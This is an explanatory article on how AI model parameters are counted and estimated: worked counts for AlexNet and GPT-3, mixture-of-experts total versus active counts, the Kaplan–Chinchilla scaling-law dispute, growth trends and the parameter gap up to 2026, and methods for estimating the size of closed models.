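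Comparing different editions of the survey is riskier still. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the previous year to 30, while America's had grown more modestly. The 15 appears to come from the previous edition, which, according to Fudan University, counted 40 American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024. That edition used an older copy of the database, from before Epoch AI had added many of the 2024 models. It counted 55 models for the two countries combined, but the newer report counts 98 worldwide for 2024, and the United States and China account for most of the models in any recent year. The launch edition counted both years from the same copy, and in those figures Stanford HAI found that China's output had fallen.

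## How parameters are counted

When developers don't state a parameter count, Epoch AI finds the type and size of each layer, counts the parameters in each, and adds them up. If the developers have published their code, it can be quicker to load the model and count the parameters automatically. Both methods require deciding which numbers to count as parameters, and for some systems that decision changes the total by a factor of hundreds.

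### Layer by layer

In a fully connected layer, every input feeds every node, so N inputs and M nodes need N × M weights and M biases. Epoch AI's approximate rules leave out the biases. This hardly matters for a large network, but it reduces the count for the network with three middle nodes from ten to six.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each filter covers a patch of K × K points and has one weight for each point in each of the input's C channels, such as red, green and blue. The layer uses the same weights at every position, so D filters need D × K² × C weights and D biases, however large the image is.

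AlexNet has both kinds of layer. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton give the sizes needed for a count in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels across three colour channels. After the last convolution, a pooling step keeps the largest value in each small patch, which leaves a 6 × 6 grid with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers. The network connects each of these numbers to each of 4,096 nodes.

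| AlexNet layer | Weights | Parameters, with biases |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 96 × 11² × 3 | 34,944 |
| Convolution 2 | 256 × 5² × 48 | 307,456 |
| Convolution 3 | 384 × 3² × 256 | 885,120 |
| Convolution 4 | 384 × 3² × 192 | 663,936 |
| Convolution 5 | 256 × 3² × 192 | 442,624 |
| Fully connected 1 | 9,216 × 4,096 | 37,752,832 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,781,312 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4,096 × 1,000 | 4,097,000 |
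| Total | | 60,965,224 |

The three fully connected layers hold 96 per cent of the parameters. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) gives exactly the same total, while Krizhevsky and colleagues round it to 60 million.

*Tensor Contraction Layers for Parsimonious Deep Nets* (2017) gives a total of 62,378,344 instead. AlexNet did not fit in the memory of one graphics chip, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it across two. In the second, fourth and fifth layers, each filter connects only to the channels on its own chip. Connecting those filters to all the channels would add 1,413,120 weights, which is the difference between the two totals. The larger total is therefore for a slightly different network, though the two differ by only 2 per cent.

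The layers with the most parameters don't do most of the work. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), AlexNet's first convolution takes 211 million operations with 35 thousand weights, and its first fully connected layer takes 75 million operations with 38 million weights. The convolution needs so many because it applies each filter at 55 × 55 positions. *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks* (2014) estimates that convolutional layers generally do 90 to 95 per cent of the computation with about 5 per cent of the parameters. Krizhevsky and colleagues also found that removing any one of AlexNet's convolutional layers made its results worse, although by their reckoning none held more than 1 per cent of the parameters. (The third actually holds 1.5 per cent.)

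### Transformers

A transformer is a stack of blocks with the same design. Inside it, a list of d numbers represents each token, and d is called the width. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count the parameters of a standard block. Attention uses four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights. The feed-forward part expands the list from d numbers to 4d and shrinks it again, which takes 8d². With L blocks, the total is

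N ≈ 12 × L × d².

GPT-3 has 96 blocks and a width of 12,288, so N is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 173.9 billion. A table with one row of 12,288 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary adds 618 million, and a smaller table for the 2,048 positions in the text adds 25 million. The total is 174.6 billion, which most people round to 175 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses the 174.6 billion figure to calculate GPT-3's training compute. But its appendix about fake news articles lists the same model as "200B", so a volunteer who copied from that page would record a count about 15 per cent too high.

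In its last step, a language model turns its d numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using a matrix as large as the token table. The calculated count matches GPT-3's total only if the model uses the token table for this step too and the count includes it once.

Epoch AI's worked example for the original Transformer makes an error on this point, but a second error cancels it, so the total matches the reported 213 million. The example counts three separate tables, with 93 million parameters in total, although the Transformer's designers used one shared table. It also uses 64 instead of 1,024 as the width of the input to the attention layers, which greatly undercounts their parameters. With the correct width, the blocks have about 176 million parameters, and a single table for some 37,000 tokens adds 38 million.

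### Tables, stored examples and families

The table of token rows is called an embedding. Looking up a row takes no arithmetic, and Epoch AI counts it as zero operations, so a developer can add many parameters to the embedding with little extra compute.

Word2Vec, a 2013 system that gave words with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, consisted almost entirely of tables of these lists. Villalobos and colleagues list a large version, dated 2014, with about 10 billion parameters, more than 300 times the level their trend line reached in 2018. They treated it as an outlier because word embeddings differ so much from most other systems. This is sensible for a trend line, but the difference is one of degree, since language models also contain embeddings.

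Recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, can have even larger tables, with rows for users, products and other items. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's recommender system, the biggest model in the 2021 list of 139 systems. Epoch AI gives it 12 trillion parameters, almost 70 times as many as GPT-3. Villalobos and colleagues' range stops at about two trillion, so they seem to have left it out.

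The parameter counts of older translation programs depend on which numbers are treated as parameters. Hiero, from 2005, learned a long list of matching phrases from translated texts, with scores based on how often the phrases occurred together. A small set of trained weights determined how much each kind of score mattered. Hiero's parameter count is enormous if it includes every score and tiny if it includes only the weights. Epoch AI evidently counted the scores, since it cites Hiero as one reason language systems were historically larger than others.

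These choices affect how the history of the field looks. Villalobos and colleagues found about four roughly tenfold jumps in the size of the largest language system, with Hiero, Watson, Word2Vec and GPT-3. (So their data included Watson, although it is missing from Epoch AI's later hardware table.) At least two of the four jumps are due in large part to counting tables as parameters.

There is often no agreed rule for counting parameters outside neural networks. Epoch AI counts the learnable parameters of any kind of model, but its counting rules cover only neural network layers. The 2021 list also included support vector machines. In their common "kernel" form, these classify a new example by comparing it with some stored training examples. A support vector machine that stores 1,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels has 1,001 parameters if you count a weight for each image and a bias, or 785,001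 if you also count the pixels.

A decision tree sorts examples by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a taxi ride was longer than 5 kilometres. A tree with 100 possible final answers needs 99 questions. Counting the thresholds and the final answers gives 199 parameters, and also counting the choice of what each question asks about gives 298. The difference is small, but training also determines the number of questions, so nobody can state the tree's size before training.

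Anyone compiling a list of models must also choose which versions of each model to include. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million parameters to 175 billion. The 2021 list included the version a paper presented as the main one, or the largest, and sometimes included several. The 2022 rule was stricter and allowed only the largest version from each paper, which excluded the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, for example.

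Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, needed sizes for 851,000 models on Hugging Face, too many to count layers by hand. They read the parameter count from a field in the model's files where they could, and otherwise estimated it from the size of the files, which raised coverage from 23.6 to 98 per cent. File size is a reasonable guide because each parameter in a given format takes up a fixed amount of space. AlexNet's parameters, for example, take up 244 megabytes at 32 bits each. But many developers store parameters in 16, 8 or even 4 bits, so files of the same size can hold very different numbers of them. In a check, the estimates accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in model size, which is good enough for averages but risky for a single model.

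### The counting choice behind a disputed scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters, training data or training compute. Developers use such laws to decide how large a model to train on a given budget. If C is the training compute, the best number of parameters N grows roughly as

N ∝ Cᵃ.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated the exponent a at 0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at 0.50, in a study known as Chinchilla, after its model. With 1,000 times more compute, the recommended model would be 155 times larger using Kaplan's exponent and 32 times larger using Hoffmann's.

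Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter count, N, because with embeddings included, performance seemed to depend on the number of blocks as well as on size. Without them, models of different depths followed a single trend.

Small language models consist mostly of embeddings. One of the models in that comparison had two blocks and a width of 128, so the 12 × L × d² formula gives 0.4 million parameters. Its embedding tables held another 6.6 million, or 94 per cent of the total, compared with 0.4 per cent in GPT-3. The share of embeddings shrinks as models grow, so a count without them rises faster than the full count. By a formula in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), when the count without embeddings rises from 1 million to 100 million, the full count rises only 21-fold.

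Pearce and Song recalculated the Chinchilla study's law without embeddings, for the range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used. They got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which of two published sets of constants they used. They also trained five models and got 0.49 with all parameters and 0.74 without embeddings. The results match closely, but the largest of the five models had only 4.6 million parameters and the smallest must have been almost entirely embeddings, so the experiment shows the effect of leaving out embeddings at its most extreme.

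In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) worked at much larger scale, with more than 900 training runs and models of up to 901 million parameters. They first imitated Kaplan and colleagues' procedure on two text datasets, then changed one thing at a time.

| Procedure | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
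| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The exponents start above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88. They got 0.73 by adjusting for their batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters.

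The last layer scores every token in the vocabulary. This takes arithmetic, unlike looking up a row, but Kaplan and colleagues left it out of their counts of both compute and model size. Porian and colleagues calculate that the omission understates compute by about 10 per cent for their larger models and 90 per cent for their smallest. The warm-up is the opening stretch of training, when the corrections gradually get bigger. Kaplan and colleagues made it equally long for every model, and some small models should have finished training before it ended. The tuning in the last row mainly fixed batches that were too big for small models.

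The final procedure drops the decay again, so tuning should be compared with the row for warm-up. On that basis, counting accounts for 38 per cent of the fall in the exponent on RefinedWeb, and warm-up and tuning account for 31 per cent each. On OpenWebText2 the shares are 48, 28 and 25 per cent. These shares might change if the corrections were made in a different order. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the higher exponent to the decay of the learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model's parameters, but matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03.

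Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to parameter counting than Porian and colleagues do, partly because they were explaining the adjusted exponent of 0.73, not the raw 0.88. Porian and colleagues' estimate is more convincing because their experiments used about a thousand times as much compute and tested the effect of warm-up, which Pearce and Song had missed. Both groups conclude that counting was the largest single factor.

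The mistake mattered because Kaplan and colleagues' law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Some of the growth in parameter counts in the early 2020s may therefore have resulted from how they counted parameters in very small models. Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters. This is also the better rule for a list of milestones, because developers normally publish the total.

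### Mixture-of-experts models

A standard transformer runs every token through all the weights in its blocks. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, in a block and uses only a few of them for each token. Since the feed-forward part holds two thirds of a standard block's parameters, duplicating it makes a model much larger.

A small trained layer called the router gives every expert a score for each token. The model runs the token through the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those that scored higher. Each block of experts has its own router, so the model chooses experts again at every block. Every token also passes through the attention layers and, in some models, through a shared expert.

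This is why such a model has two parameter counts. If s is the number of parameters that every token uses, e is the size of one expert (summed over all blocks), E is the number of experts and k is the number chosen, then

total parameters = s + E × e
active parameters = s + k × e.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has 80 billion total parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token. NVIDIA's *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture* lists 512 routed experts, with 10 active per token. The 502 inactive experts therefore hold the 77 billion inactive parameters, or about 0.15 billion each. The 10 active experts hold about 1.5 billion, which leaves about 1.5 billion parameters that are used for every token. These values are approximate because the published counts are rounded.

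Alibaba includes both counts in the model's name, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, where "A" stands for active. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen3-Next builds on a faster MoE architecture* (2025) compares it with the company's flagship at the time, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which had 235 billion parameters in total and used 22 billion per token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert might be used for the next token. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, but it needs only about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Using the total in the formula for training compute would give an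 estimate about 31 times too high.

Thompson now lists both total and active parameter counts in his table of language models, on the grounds that the total reflects a model's full capacity and the active count reflects the computation needed to run it. Epoch AI's database has a single field for parameters, so its users have to look up active counts elsewhere.

The total parameter count includes every expert, even those the router never picks. In early training runs of Arcee AI's Trinity Large, an American model with about 400 billion parameters, some experts stopped being used at all and the model stopped improving, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Arcee traced the problem to its method for spreading tokens across the experts, which made corrections of the same size whether an expert was slightly or massively overloaded. The model's parameter count would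 have been the same without a fix. The finished model uses 4 of its 256 experts and about 13 billion parameters per token.

News reports tend to lead with the total. NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants* gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, but no active count. About 90 billion parameters would be active if K3 used the same share as K2, and about 260 billion if it used the same share as Qwen3-235B-A22B. The total alone therefore leaves the computation per token uncertain by a factor of about three. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the same total as Kimi K2 has, but the two models may not cost the same to run.

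Parameters can also be inactive in models without experts. In T5, a Google language model from 2019, one half processes the input and the other generates the output. Brown and colleagues therefore counted only half of its parameters as active for each token when they estimated its training compute.

Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 model for phones and laptops, comes in sizes called E2B and E4B, where "E" stands for "effective". The two versions have about 5 billion and 8 billion parameters. Many of these are in each layer's embedding tables, which a device can keep outside its AI chip's fast memory. When it does, the models need about as much fast memory as ordinary models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. The "E" number therefore describes memory use, unlike the "A" number in Alibaba's model names, which describes arithmetic, and neither belongs in a column of total parameters.

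## Parameter counts from 1952 to 2026

The two main studies of how parameter counts have changed over time, from 2021 and 2022, both found that models grew slowly for decades and then much faster from around 2018, mostly because of language models. Growth since 2022 is harder to describe because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped saying how large their models are, though the largest open models have passed a trillion parameters.

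### Slow growth until 2018, then fast growth

In their Epoch AI article, Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón estimated growth rates by eye from their 2021 list of 139 systems. They found that model size doubled every 18 to 24 months in all domains from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018. After that, language models doubled in size every 3 to 5 months according to one passage of the article and every 4 to 8 months according to another. Over three years, a model size that doubles every three months grows by a factor of about 4,000, while one that doubles every eight months grows by a factor of about 23. The article is therefore decent evidence that language models began growing faster, but it doesn't establish how much faster.

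They found no such jump in 2011 or 2012, when deep learning took off in computer vision. They took this as weak evidence that the deep learning revolution continued an existing trend, in which learned systems had been improving steadily and happened to overtake other methods around then. But the parameter counts are equally consistent with somebody having found a much better way to train networks of the same size, because a parameter count doesn't measure how well a network uses its parameters.

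Game-playing systems were smaller than vision systems, which surprised the compilers, since playing games seems harder than labelling pictures. They concluded that size depends on how much a system gains from extra parameters, and that models for complex tasks run into other limits first. They couldn't say why language models had grown so fast. People might have noticed that larger models worked better, or new architectures such as the Transformer might have made larger models more worthwhile.

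In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues fitted trend lines to 238 systems.

| Systems | Number | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 39.1 months | 0.62 |
| All, 2018 to 2022 | 129 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 0.31 |
| Below 20 billion parameters, 2018 to 2022 | 102 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.25 |
| Above 70 billion parameters, 2018 to 2022 | 27 | 0 | No trend | 0.00 |

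The doubling time before 2018 is about twice the 2021 estimate, probably because this trend line starts in 1952 instead of 2000. The total growth after 2018 is less clear. The paper's abstract gives five orders of magnitude in four years, and a shorter summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives four, but a trend line rising 0.9 orders of magnitude a year gains only 3.6 in that time. The larger figures seem to compare a typical system of 2018 with the largest systems of 2022, which exaggerates the growth of typical systems.

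Parameter counts grew by about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year in all domains before 2018. Afterwards they grew fastest in language models and at a moderate pace in vision models, while growth slowed in game-playing systems. Differences between domains may also explain why growth in model size sped up around 2018, about three years after growth in training compute did. Villalobos and colleagues point out that language models have many parameters for the compute they use, while game-playing systems have few. AlphaZero, for example, had fewer parameters than AlexNet but took far more compute to train. Model size could therefore jump without a matching jump in compute when the biggest budgets moved from games to language.

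### What an R² of 0.31 means

R² is the share of the variation in some data that a trend line accounts for. Here the data are the logarithms of model sizes, and the line is based only on the date. An R² of 1 would mean that every system sat exactly on the line. The R² here is 0.31, so the date accounts for 31 per cent of the variation and leaves 69 per cent unexplained.

If the 129 systems were spread evenly over the four years, a slope of 0.9 and an R² of 0.31 would imply that a typical system's parameter count differed from the line by a factor of about 30. Where the line is at a billion parameters, about a third of systems would have had either fewer than 30 million or more than 30 billion.

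The growth was still real. Scatter partly averages out over 129 systems, and on the same assumption a standard 95 per cent interval for the slope is about 0.6 to 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling time between 3.3 and 6 months. R² also tends to be lower for short periods, because there is less growth for the line to explain. The line describes the average system between 2018 and 2022 reasonably well, but it predicts the parameter count of any particular system very poorly.

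A weak fit can also mean that a single straight line is the wrong shape. Villalobos and colleagues suspected this because the systems after 2018 seemed to form two groups. Those below 20 billion parameters grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while those above 70 billion showed no trend. If so, much of the single line's steepness comes from the sudden arrival of 27 very large models, like the flagships in the made-up field.

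They warn that cutting a small dataset into so many pieces risks overfitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern. Sorting systems by the quantity being measured is also a problem. A developer whose models grow past 20 billion parameters drops out of the lower group, which holds that group's trend line down. In the upper group, a few giant mixture-of-experts models came early, so its language models appear to shrink over time. Without two of those early models, Switch and GShard, the trend is flat.

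### The parameter gap

From 2020 on, researchers published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but hardly any in between. Derek Jones was the first to notice this, and it became known as the parameter gap. GPT-3 opened the gap by being ten times larger than any earlier language model. Later models narrowed it from both sides. Google's FLAN reduced the ratio between the gap's upper and lower edges to about 8, DeepMind's Chinchilla to about 4, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI, to 3.5.

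Villalobos and colleagues ran a simulation to see whether chance could have produced such a gap. They fitted one exponential trend with random scatter to all 238 systems and used it to generate 10,000 artificial histories with the same dates. They then measured the widest gap in each history, counting only gaps with at least ten systems on either side. They put the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at around 1 in 100,000. They presumably extrapolated this figure from the distribution of results, since even one such gap in 10,000 runs would give a probability of 1 in 10,000.

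The figure also overstates the case. Vision and game-playing systems had not reached these sizes, so they provide little evidence about why the range was empty. The probability was 0.02 for language models alone and 0.23 for the mixed category of other systems. The simulation also assumed a steady growth rate since the 1950s, although growth had sped up sharply in 2018, and that assumption may explain some of the improbability. A probability of 0.02 is fair evidence of a real gap, but the gap could still be a coincidence.

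Some models did fall in this range. Anthropic had one with 52 billion parameters, but it didn't meet the notability criteria. The rule of taking only the largest model from each paper excluded a 39-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA, a 62-billion version of PaLM and a 68-billion version of FLAN. Villalobos and colleagues argue that this rule doesn't explain why so few papers had their largest model in that range.

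Jones's explanation for the gap was that above about 50 billion parameters, a specially built supercomputer becomes cheaper than rented cloud hardware, which would discourage people from training models just below that size. Villalobos and colleagues reject this because developers trained most models on both sides of the gap with chips that anyone could rent.

Villalobos and colleagues take the memory limits of chips more seriously. With standard methods, a graphics chip of the time could hold only one or two billion parameters during training, and a single machine with 8 or 16 such chips could hold about 20 billion. Anything larger had to be split across machines with slower connections between them, which required a lot of new engineering. Once a team had done that work, it made sense to build something much bigger than 20 billion. The threshold existed, but the practitioners they asked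 didn't mention it as a major reason for their choices.

A similar limit applies when people run a finished model. One chip could hold a model with 20 billion parameters but not one with 40 billion, and EleutherAI gave this as a reason for stopping at 20 billion. Meta also aimed to make large models widely available, yet it released OPT-175B, which needed 16 chips to run. Splitting a model across chips is also easier when running it than when training it.

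Differences in laboratories' wealth wouldn't fully explain the two groups. Rich laboratories may have built the large models and everyone else the small ones, but that doesn't explain why the rich laboratories never chose a size in the middle. They also built many small models, including DeepMind's Retro-7B.

Villalobos and colleagues think the evidence best supports competition as the explanation for the gap. GPT-3 had shown that larger models performed better, so anyone who wanted to beat it at generating text needed either a larger model or a new idea, like the one Chinchilla's developers had. Most models above the gap set records for generating English or Chinese text. Those below it mostly did other things, such as handling Arabic or Japanese or testing a new algorithm. But if competition produces gaps, one should have followed every big jump in size, and none followed Word2Vec. They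 suggest that the GPT-3 jump was different because it also raised training costs and because researchers had begun to take scaling laws seriously.

### Whether the gap closed

Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the gap would probably disappear within a couple of years, and it largely did. The largest model in Meta's first Llama family, released in February 2023, had 65 billion parameters. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) lists 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, and six of them have between 24 and 35 billion. Several of these six are the largest in their family, such as Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at 27 billion, so the rule of one model per paper wouldn't exclude them.

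The same list has no models between 35 and 70 billion parameters. Nikolić chose the models for another purpose and took at most two versions from each family, so the gap is weak evidence. But it is roughly what we would expect if the memory limit of a single chip matters. At two bytes per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip, while a 50-billion-parameter model takes up 100 gigabytes and doesn't. Memory may therefore have influenced the choice of model sizes more than Villalobos and colleagues thought.

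They also predicted that smaller notable models would stop competing on the same benchmarks after a sudden jump in size. This was less accurate than their first prediction, as small models soon caught up with GPT-3's successors. OLMo 3.1 Think has 32 billion parameters, well inside the old gap, and Stanford HAI found it comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks.

### Frontier models shrink while open models grow

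By late 2024 the best language models seemed to be getting smaller. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) describes how OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and this figure comes from leaks. GPT-4 was about ten times the size of GPT-3 and came out two years and nine months later. At that rate, the best models would have had about 8 trillion parameters by December 2024. Erdil instead estimated about 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

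Both of those figures are guesses, so the most reliable evidence comes from models whose size is public. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 has 70 billion, and both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a combined benchmark index. If the leak is right, Llama 3.3 has about 1/26 as many parameters as GPT-4. GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, so the difference in active parameters was smaller.

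Erdil attributed the reversal mostly to the cost of serving many users and to better ways of training small models, and did not expect it to last. Erdil gave an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 per cent chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

Growth soon resumed among open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 reached a trillion parameters in July 2025. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 then led China's industry with 1.6 trillion each. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook them in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, was working on a model with 2.7 trillion.

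Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after announcing the model, which settled how many of its parameters are active. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives 104 billion, with 16 of 896 experts in use at a time. From K2 to K3, the total parameter count grew 2.8-fold in a year and the active count 3.3-fold. The total therefore doubled about every eight months, the same rate as from 2018 to 2022 for models below the gap, though two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

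Over a longer period, growth looks much slower. The largest systems in the 2022 study had about two trillion parameters, so K3 is only 1.4 times larger. If the trend of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year had continued for another four years, sizes would have grown about 4,000-fold. The comparison slightly understates K3's progress over the earlier systems, because most of them were mixture-of-experts models whose developers spent little compute on each parameter. Even so, extending the 2022 trend to 2026 would have overestimated sizes by a factor of a thousand or more.

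### What people download

Most people use much smaller models than these. Longpre and colleagues found that the average size of a model downloaded from Hugging Face rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of very large models raised the average.

DeepSeek-R1 may account for most of the rise. It has about 670 billion parameters and received 2.8 per cent of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, which is enough to add about 19 billion to an average weighted by downloads. This estimate is rough because the 20.8 billion figure comes from a somewhat different set of downloads.

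Longpre and colleagues summarise the increase as 17-fold since 2020. Their table gives an average of 215 million parameters for the years up to 2022, which would make the increase nearly 100-fold. The 17-fold figure seems to be the ratio of the 2025 average to the average for all earlier years combined.

They also compared the models people download with the ones developers create. The average new model is larger than the average downloaded one, and its size is growing faster. They conclude that developers are scaling up faster than most users can follow, and that users may lag by more than a year. This seems plausible for the largest models, which need a whole server to run. But many users may never move to larger models, since 400 million parameters are enough for sorting documents or searching text. A list of milestones is therefore a poor guide to the size of the models in everyday use.

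### Where the record breaks off

Stanford HAI reports that parameter counts of notable models have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, while training compute has continued to rise. It warns that the reported counts probably understate real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models. For example, *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* details the 2026 model's prices and features but lists its architecture and parameter count as undisclosed.

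The plateau could be partly real, since Erdil gives good reasons to think that some leading models shrank after GPT-4. But a chart of published counts can't show whether they grew again. The data also end in February 2026, before Kimi K3. The secrecy matters less for training compute because outsiders can often estimate it from the hardware, whereas they need more indirect evidence to estimate parameter counts.

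A model's serving speed and price can be used to estimate its size. Chips must repeatedly read a model's active parameters from memory to produce text, so a larger model is slower or more expensive to run. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens a second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated the speed and cost of running scaled-down versions of GPT-4 on recent Nvidia chips, and found that one about an eighth of the size would match GPT-4o.

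Erdil says the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Its weakest part is probably the profit margin, which nobody outside OpenAI knows. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* also cautions that prices don't necessarily reflect the cost of running a model. The method also assumes that GPT-4o uses the same share of its parameters per token as GPT-4. If OpenAI made GPT-4o sparser, it could have many more total parameters and run just as fast.

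Leaks and remarks by executives are another source of parameter counts. They can be exactly right, but they come without an error margin, and outsiders usually can't check them. Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for the model behind Grok-3 and Grok-4 is the most useful so far, because it can be used to test other people's estimates.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

A newer approach estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it has to store facts in its parameters, such as the year a small museum opened, so a model that knows more of them should be larger. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions of increasing obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.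 For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count, which makes sense if all the experts store facts.

Li then estimated each model's size from its score and a line fitted to the other 92 models. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two. The 90 per cent interval is a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The worst estimates put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion when it has 109 billion.

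Refusals are a serious problem because they are scored the same as a lack of knowledge. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds. GPT-4.1, by contrast, nearly always guesses when it lacks the knowledge to answer, which may help explain why its estimate of 2.2 trillion is twice that of the later GPT-5.4.

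The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's scoring didn't match the paper's description and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty, and the estimate fell to 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only a few of the open models Li used to fit the line had a trillion parameters or more, so estimates in that range are extrapolations.

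*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also reports that factual recall rises with the logarithm of model size. The R² is 0.79 for 16 models that use all their parameters, and 0.71 after adding 12 more, some of which are mixture-of-experts models. Llama models recall more than their size predicts, and Gemma and Qwen models recall less. Training data and methods evidently matter too, and these are not public for the closed models.

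Nikolić used famous texts instead of obscure facts, reasoning that every large model has been trained on them and that larger models memorize them more exactly. For the 19 models that use all their parameters, every estimate was within a factor of two of the actual count. For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić gives only a lower bound, which can be very loose. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion parameters, but its bound is 111 billion.

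All 16 of Nikolić's lower bounds for mixture-of-experts models were correct, but the reasoning behind them isn't fully reliable. Nikolić argues that such a model can't appear larger than its total size, yet the raw estimate for WizardLM-2 was 302 billion parameters, and the model has 176 billion. The bound held only because Nikolić halves every estimate as a precaution.

### How well the estimates agree

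The table compares the methods on five closed models. Li doesn't give a size for GPT-4o, but the model's score of 65.4 per cent corresponds to about 390 billion parameters on Li's line. The intervals for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 use Li's general factor of 3.2.

| Model | Erdil, speed and price | Li, obscure facts (90% interval) | Nikolić, lower bound | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
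| GPT-4o | 200 billion | 390 billion (120 billion to 1.2 trillion) | 111 billion | None |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9 trillion) | 111 billion | None |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 1.1 trillion (0.3 to 3.4 trillion) | 111 billion | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 1.3 trillion (0.4 to 4.2 trillion) | 433 billion | None |
| Grok-3 | None | 2.1 trillion (0.6 to 6.6 trillion) | None | 3 trillion |

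Nothing in the table is contradictory, but the ranges are so wide that contradictions would be unlikely. Only the Grok-3 estimates can be checked, because Musk gave a figure for that model. Li's estimate is about 30 per cent too low, which is a good result for this method. Li also gives almost the same size for Grok-4, which is consistent with the two models having the same base. Thompson's estimate for the two models matched Musk's figure.

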